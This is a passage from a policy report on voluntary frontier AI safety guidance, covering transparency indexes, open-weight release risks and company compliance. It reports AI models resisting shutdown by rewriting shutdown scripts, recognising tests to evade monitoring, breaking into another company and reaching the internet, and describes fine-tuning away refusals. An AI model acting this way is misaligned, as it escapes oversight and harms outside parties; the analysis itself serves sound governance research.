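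There is still good evidence of a real decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Among the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while the other four lost fewer than ten each. A harder test doesn't easily explain such unequal falls, because it would lower most scores a little. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

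Stanford HAI attributes the pattern to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. This explanation fits IBM, which scored 95 while others scored 14, better than it fits the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

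The index measures openness in general, so it is only a rough guide to openness about safety. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, so disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing risk thresholds. A company also gets credit for publishing its thresholds even if they are far too high. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on information sharing, and in July 2026 it gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and no other company more than a D+. But these grades don't measure disclosure alone, because their ten indicators include a company's position on safety regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. For both indexes, the individual indicators are a better guide to safety disclosure than the totals.

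### Reports on the G7 code

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the main international scheme for voluntary reporting, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It launched the framework in February 2025 at the G7's request. Organisations answer structured questions, based on the eleven actions in the G7 code, about how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information. The OECD publishes their answers in full.

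By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Most of the other organisations build applications or use AI in their business, and the list includes RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a Korean preparatory school. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of frontier safety.

The second version of the questionnaire, from May 2026, is deliberately broader. It is simpler for small firms, has different questions for model developers and for organisations that only use models, and covers agents. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, according to OECD (2026). By 19 November, only about 20 of the organisations the OECD named had a 2026 report on the public list. Those without one included Mistral AI, one of the few frontier developers named.

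The quality of the reports is harder to judge, because the OECD doesn't review or verify them before publishing them. It also warns that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. The answers mostly describe an organisation's general practices, so they can't replace test results for a particular model. They may be more useful to the organisations themselves. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* says one aim of the scheme is for developers to learn from their peers, and the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that participants reported internal benefits from writing the reports. To make the answers more useful to outsiders, the OECD could ask frontier developers to link each one to a system card, incident report or other evidence.

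### Good and bad reasons for withholding

Publishing some test details would help attackers. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and a transcript in which a model solves a weapons problem may stay dangerous permanently. The number of successful attacks and the effort each one took are much safer to publish. A company can also name the security standard it follows to protect its weights without describing the weak points in its network.

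Publishing test questions helps others reproduce the results, but it also risks the questions ending up in training data. The transparency index gives a point for publishing the code and prompts behind risk tests, so a company that keeps its questions private for good reason could lose that point. A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish the method and a few sample questions, let independent evaluators run the full set, and release the questions once the test is no longer in use.

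Trade secrecy justifies withholding less than companies sometimes suggest. It is a good reason to keep a training recipe private, but a rival would gain little from the results of dangerous-capability tests or a data filter's error rates. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic withheld the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, yet published a lengthy system card. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose much more than that and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand such information, and it has fewer frontier secrets to lose.

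### Different details for different readers

Tiered disclosure answers most of these objections by giving sensitive material to fewer people instead of to nobody. The UK government included a version of it among its nine processes in 2023. Guidance could divide the material roughly like this:

| Material | Public | Vetted researchers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Method, harmless example, results with uncertainty | Most questions and transcripts | Everything |
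| Attacks that beat the safeguards | Number, effort required, whether fixed | The attacks, after a fix | The attacks, immediately |
| Protection of the weights | Standard followed and who checked | Usually nothing more | Known weaknesses |
| Incidents | Cause, effects and changes | Logs without personal details | Early warning and full logs |
| Model size and training recipe | At the company's choice | Where a study needs it, under a confidentiality agreement | Where it affects the risk |

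Companies could hide embarrassing information from the public by sharing it only with governments. To prevent this, a developer should publish a list of what it has withheld, why, who has received it, and when it will reconsider the decision. The list would show whether anyone outside the company had seen the withheld evidence, without revealing any secrets. Someone other than the developer should also choose the vetted researchers, because the developer could leave out its critics.

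Wider access will not settle every doubt. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is hard to examine because its owner keeps the method secret, so requiring disclosure would largely solve the problem. Frontier models can recognise tests and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve that. His broader comparison rests on one person's ratings of six cases, and he offers its patterns as hypotheses, but OpenAI's own findings about Astra support his point about frontier models. Those findings also support disclosure, because outsiders can allow for a model's ability to evade monitoring only if its developer tells them about it.

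## How should guidance treat models whose weights are released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw a faulty model, watch for misuse, block an attacker's account or tighten its filters, because people can run their own copies on private machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that these losses are permanent.

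Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so they remain after release, but anyone who has the weights can train them away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to an OpenAI model with further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did as well as before on general benchmarks. Attackers may not need to retrain a model at all. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI asked again.

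People who download a model's weights don't get the filters that run on the developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and know that no supplier will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with the weights. Competition from open models also pushes prices down, though attackers would save money too. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek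 V4-Pro.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually called for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

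Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of a gap of about 5.7 months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for AI capabilities in general.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat the jump as quickly. The gap matters because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

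### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, earlier open models, search engines and textbooks. If a model only provides information found in any library, releasing it adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

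It is fairer to compare Kimi K3 with what an attacker could already download, or get from a closed model with its safeguards on, than with the best closed models without safeguards. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker can't do, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 seems to add nothing when compared with the US models in those tests. On average, it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks built on real browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the US models did so in about 20.

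By that standard, Kimi K3 does add some risk. GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, reached only step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, as four closed models had done before it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the extra risk is probably small for a well-run company, but it is real for a badly run one.

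The test needs evidence that is often missing. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed the case for restricting open weights. Its report, as quoted by the think tank TechFreedom (2024), found insufficient evidence on marginal risks and benefits to conclude that restrictions were warranted, but did not rule them out. Two years later, tests like those of Kimi K3 measure capability much better, but they still cannot show how many people would use that capability to do harm.

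### Where the test fails

Suppose guidance allows a developer to publish any model whose chance of completing a dangerous task is at most five percentage points above that of the best open model, which now succeeds 10% of the time. If six companies publish in turn, each at the limit, the best open model will then succeed 40% of the time. The companies will have quadrupled the success rate even though each of them followed the guidance.

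This could easily happen. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out only about a month apart. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about a series of releases that each look harmless, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Comparing test scores also does not account for the cost of running a model. If an open model is no more capable than its rivals but forty times cheaper to run, an attacker can make forty times as many attempts with the same money. Ease of fine-tuning matters for the same reason.

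Guidance can deal with most of this by adding a ceiling that doesn't move when rivals publish. A developer would keep the weights of any model above the ceiling private, whatever else was already available. For models below it, marginal risk would help decide how much testing and delay a release needs. Where to put the ceiling is harder to decide and depends on how much one values the benefits of open models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks at the time, but that this could change with the next generation.

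### Hostile fine-tuning: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers of open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are of limited use when attackers can change the model. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" threshold in the company's safety framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

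Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

- **Biology:** they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols, so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.
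- **Cybersecurity:** they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The biology training improved the model's performance considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. But it scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model under the High threshold, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. It also did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing.

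The cyber training had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level challenges stayed within the margin of error, and the model failed on every simulated network unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

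OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, and the company published the weights. The conclusion seems reasonable for that model. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the comparison errs toward caution. But their training dataset was fairly small, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so a well-funded government might be able to increase the model's dangerous capabilities further.

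OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that cut. Halving the data is a much weaker filter than the near-complete removal in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, where filtering did make models resist hostile fine-tuning.

Few developers can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model. Removing a model's refusals is much cheaper, so guidance can ask every open-weight developer to do that and test the result. It could reserve the full attempt to raise dangerous abilities for models near a threshold. In both cases, the developer's report should give the attacker's assumed budget, the data and the training method, because a claim that the fine-tuned model was safe could otherwise rest on very little fine-tuning.

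### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks the results of each step before taking the next. It might start with a hosted service, then share the weights with vetted researchers and security firms, and finally publish them.

Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the hosted launch, which gave the institutes time for a useful test but not a thorough one. They called their results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for the model came from a single benchmark. Moonshot had also announced the release date in advance. A staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can delay the next stage, so a developer would do better to announce the conditions for publishing the weights than to announce a date.

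A longer hosted stage would give defenders more time too, but the users who most need a private copy would have to wait while competitors publish. It also can't reveal everything, because users can't modify a hosted model as freely as one they download.

### Documentation, hosts and adapters

A firm building a homework tutor on an open model may try the model on the developer's website first and assume that the downloaded version has the same filters. The documentation should therefore state which protections are in the weights and which exist only on the developer's servers. It should also include the results of tests run without the server-side protections, and an address for reporting faults. Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that develops guidance with companies, academics and civil society. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* adds suggested uses, known limitations,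 ways to reduce risks and safe practices for building on the model to this list.

Many customers pay a hosting company to run an open model instead of downloading it. The host can watch for misuse, add filters and close accounts, which is control the developer gave up by releasing the weights. Guidance can therefore ask the same of the host as of a developer that keeps its weights private. Websites that distribute weights have less control, but they can keep the safety documentation attached and label versions whose makers have removed the model's refusals.

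Anyone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the result should repeat the safety tests, since the original developer can't test versions it has never seen. This guidance would not affect a criminal with a private copy, so it would mostly reduce careless and casual misuse.

### Partnership on AI, NIST and NTIA compared

A developer using the Partnership on AI guidance picks a level of capability (specialised, general-purpose or frontier) and a type of release (open, hosted, internal or research), then receives advice for that combination. This is sensible because an open music generator and a hosted frontier model need different precautions.

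For specialised open models, the minimum includes safety features that users can't easily remove. OpenAI's experiment showed that refusal training can't meet this standard. Testing whether fine-tuning defeats the safeguards is recommended but not required at this level, which is fair for a music generator.

The categories are outdated, though. A model may count as frontier if its provider lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world. That was unusual when GPT-4 was the example of an ordinary model, but many agents now do it, including ones far from the frontier. Measured capabilities would be a better basis for the categories.

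NIST AI 800-1 bases its advice on measured risk. When NIST published the first draft in 2024, it asked how the advice should reflect different ways of releasing a model. The AI Alliance, which advocated for open developers, wanted recommendations that were neutral between kinds of model and gave weight to the benefits of openness. Neutrality makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but less so for NIST's objective of responding to misuse after deployment. An open developer can do very little by then, so it has to put more work into the earlier objectives.

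The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is still mainly for developers, but it adds material for others in the AI supply chain. That added material is the natural place for duties on those who host or adapt released models. The last event in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the close of comments in March 2025.

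NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the federal government monitor the risks and not restrict open weights for now. To gather evidence, it said, the government should encourage standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosure. The report is written for the government and tells developers little about how to test a model. Its advice to keep monitoring the risks has held up well, though, because the case for restricting open weights may change within months.

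### China's open-weight developers

American and British guidance on open weights has limited reach because most of the capable open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The Chinese government has not said how far open release should go. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both open source and "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

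The Chinese industry commitments of 2024 included no separate promise on open weights. DeepSeek made one on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve the hosted service and the weights separately, and it will rate each model in all four areas.

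| Tier | Capability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Its standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

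Rating each area separately is a strength because a model with a mediocre overall score could still lead in one dangerous skill, as ChinaTechNews notes. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the company's server-side safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

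The main weakness of the tiers, as of any marginal-risk test, is that a model's tier can fall while the model stays just as dangerous. A model that counts as L3 today drops to L2 once closed models pull ahead, and to L1 once a rival publishes a stronger one. The red lines are meant to be a fixed limit. They draw on categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but DeepSeek applies them by expert judgement without numerical thresholds, and under the tier rules it doesn't analyse L1 models against them at all. Testing without server filters is also easier to pass than OpenAI's test, because the model still has the refusals trained into its weights.

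DeepSeek's own staff decide whether to release a model's weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and that it invites outside experts when necessary. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek says it will keep its safety evaluation teams independent of its release teams, and that each future model card will state which risks the company assessed and why it published the model. It has not promised to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, so outsiders would have to test the weights themselves after the release.

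## Do developers do what voluntary guidance asks?

Voluntary guidance can be judged by whether companies kept their promises, whether the promises changed what they did, or whether the risk from their models fell. A company can keep a promise without changing what it does, and any changes it makes may not reduce the risk much. The studies published so far mostly measure compliance, and only the part that outsiders can see.

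### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined late, in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's wording. For each indicator, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

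The promise to protect model weights has three indicators, and Anthropic's score on it shows how the method works:

- **Secure handling of the weights:** 1 point, because Anthropic described controls such as requiring two people to approve access.
- **A programme to detect insider threats:** 1 point, because its safety framework indicated that one existed.
- **Access only for staff who need it:** 0 points, because the framework discussed access tools but didn't say that Anthropic restricted access to the weights in this way.

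Two points out of three gave Anthropic 67% on this promise. Its overall score was 80%, or 24 of the 30 points.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
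| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with major social problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Companies score lowest on their promise to secure model weights, however the results are read. Wang and colleagues also give the average for this promise as 17%, because they count Palantir as meeting none of the three indicators in one place and all three in another.

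The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises more closely. Inflection's result supports this, since it signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signatories, which took the top six places, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Being a large frontier developer therefore seems to matter more than signing early.

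### What public disclosures miss

Scoring only what companies publish can make them look worse than they are. Just one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them. Adobe said it red-teamed its image generator but got no point for internal red teaming, because it hadn't made clear which risks the testing covered. Companies also have good reasons to say little about how they protect their model weights, which probably explains part of the low score for weight security.

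The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies that made no audio or image models. Anthropic received four points this way, and without those indicators its score would fall from 80% to 77%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody checked whether the security programmes companies described were running.

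The wording of the pledge left much to the scorers' judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of items, compared with about 50% if they had scored by tossing coins. A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke the pledge, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was in scope. A company that never built a model within the pledge's scope could ignore much of the pledge without violating it.

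The scores also can't show what the pledge changed, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before it and no comparison with companies that hadn't signed. Every company reported what its models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. These results are roughly what one would expect if companies mostly did what already suited them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly so that readers can tell what is new.

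### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the safety frameworks were due by a fixed date, 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the group found six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short.

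METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows a similar pattern. In March 2025 it included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen developers, counting a draft from xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none.

By December 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. The same twelve companies had already been on the list in March, after the deadline, and no other signatory published a framework in the following nine months. No later count is as broad, but the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

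The safety frameworks published after the Seoul summit are the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. In its first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, METR noted that only three signatories had published detailed policies before Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven more of the original sixteen had done so by March 2025. Some might have written one anyway, for customers or because they expected new laws, but a fixed deadline and a public list of signatories probably made them act sooner.

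The Midas Project counted six full successes, meaning that six companies had addressed every part of the pledge, but this count is much weaker evidence of how well they had done so. It gave no company more than a B-, which went to Anthropic, and found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on what they do as well as what they have promised. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

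| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means a company's preparation for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

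Some of the reviewers' findings directly concern practices that guidance recommends. No company had tested the flagship model that the index examined in a trial with human participants to see whether it helped them do harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

One objection is that an advocacy group chose the criteria. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. Some criteria reflect the institute's own views or interests. Companies earn credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and for answering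 the institute's survey.

These choices affect the grades more than the ranking. Leaving out existential safety, the area closest to the institute's campaign, and averaging the other published grades raises Anthropic to about a B-, but the order changes only in that Alibaba Cloud moves above Z.ai. Wang and colleagues, who took their criteria from the White House text, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. Because both methods reward companies that publish a lot, their agreement is weaker confirmation of the ranking than it appears.

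Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That complaint is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model. It doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta published one while it was releasing open models.

The index is most useful for facts that readers can check, such as whether a framework exists or who can overrule a safety committee. The letter grades add the panel's view of how much those facts matter. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

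### How companies have rewritten their promises

A company can stay compliant with its own policy by changing the policy. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) permits a company to change its approach as long as it publicly explains the change and its reasons.

Anthropic has made the most discussed change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks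 the whole industry should do. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the company would now consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous tests.** The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim of low risk, but the tests didn't establish high risk either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.
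- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

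Anthropic also said the old policy had worked in some respects. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, it had built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it links a specific promise to a safeguard and a date, so it is better evidence on whether promises change conduct than the scoring studies provide.

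Critics mostly object that Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post defending the rewrite, said that employees had explicitly described the policy as a firm commitment on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

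Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it didn't skip a pause that the old rules had already triggered. But people relied on the promise because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became a burden, and Anthropic withdrew it partly because of that burden. A checklist of which developers have published a framework would not show that Anthropic withdrew the promise, or why.

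Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do society little good if only one developer uses them. Later changes also extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions. Reviewers differ on the company's promise to pause. METR's December 2025 review lists conditions in the September version for halting both development and deployment, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider earlier pause commitments effectively void. Both can be right if the framework still contains the conditions but leaves the company free to decide whether to pause.

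The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, as the foundation. In August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework too. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of that framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were theoretical.

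A careful company would update its framework for new dangers. Making the framework depend on competitors is more troubling, though the reasoning is understandable. If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. METR's tally of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development also now needs correcting, because it counted Anthropic's policy as it stood before the rewrite.

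### When OpenAI stopped its own models

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, so its index misses the clearest cases of a company holding back a model on safety grounds. Three of those cases were at OpenAI, between July and October.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored the work piece by piece under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.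 The new monitoring also required ongoing extra computing, equal to roughly a fifth of the computing it monitored.

In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

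These decisions are evidence that companies' standards sometimes hurt their business. Cancelling a launch gives competitors an opportunity, and idle training capacity is expensive. The August pause also fits OpenAI's written rules for models that reach Critical.

These cases are weaker evidence that voluntary guidance caused the restraint. OpenAI had a safety framework before it signed the Seoul commitments. The first pause followed a break-in at another company, which would have alarmed OpenAI's managers and lawyers regardless of what it had signed. OpenAI also judged its own models against its own standard, and outsiders could not check the pause while it was happening. The commercial sacrifice over GPT-6.1 was also limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

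Anthropic, by contrast, told Axios that its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic has better safeguards or a higher tolerance for risk, because the two companies have no common rule for when to pause.

### Whether the risk fell

None of these studies measures whether the promises reduced risk. The Future of Life Institute comes closest with its grades for current harms, which combine safety benchmarks with reported incidents and other evidence. But the institute says readers should treat benchmark results as a minimum, and one of its reviewers called the area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

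A company can also follow more of the guidance while its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in both Wang and colleagues' ranking and the Summer 2026 index, yet models from both companies hacked outside organisations in 2026. This doesn't show that the companies' promises were useless, because the incidents might have been worse or more frequent without their safeguards. Their models are also among the most capable, which gives them more ways to cause harm, and both companies disclosed what happened.

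To estimate the effect on risk, researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed, before and after the pledges. Hardly any such companies exist, because most leading developers signed at least one of the two pledges. Serious incidents are also too rare, and companies report them too unevenly, for researchers to learn much from simply counting them before and after.

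Researchers could make more progress by studying one promised safeguard at a time. For Anthropic's classifiers, they could measure how much effort an attacker needs with the classifiers on and off, then use internal records to judge whether the company would have built them without its policy. This would connect one promise to a measured reduction in danger, though the risk from every other model would remain.

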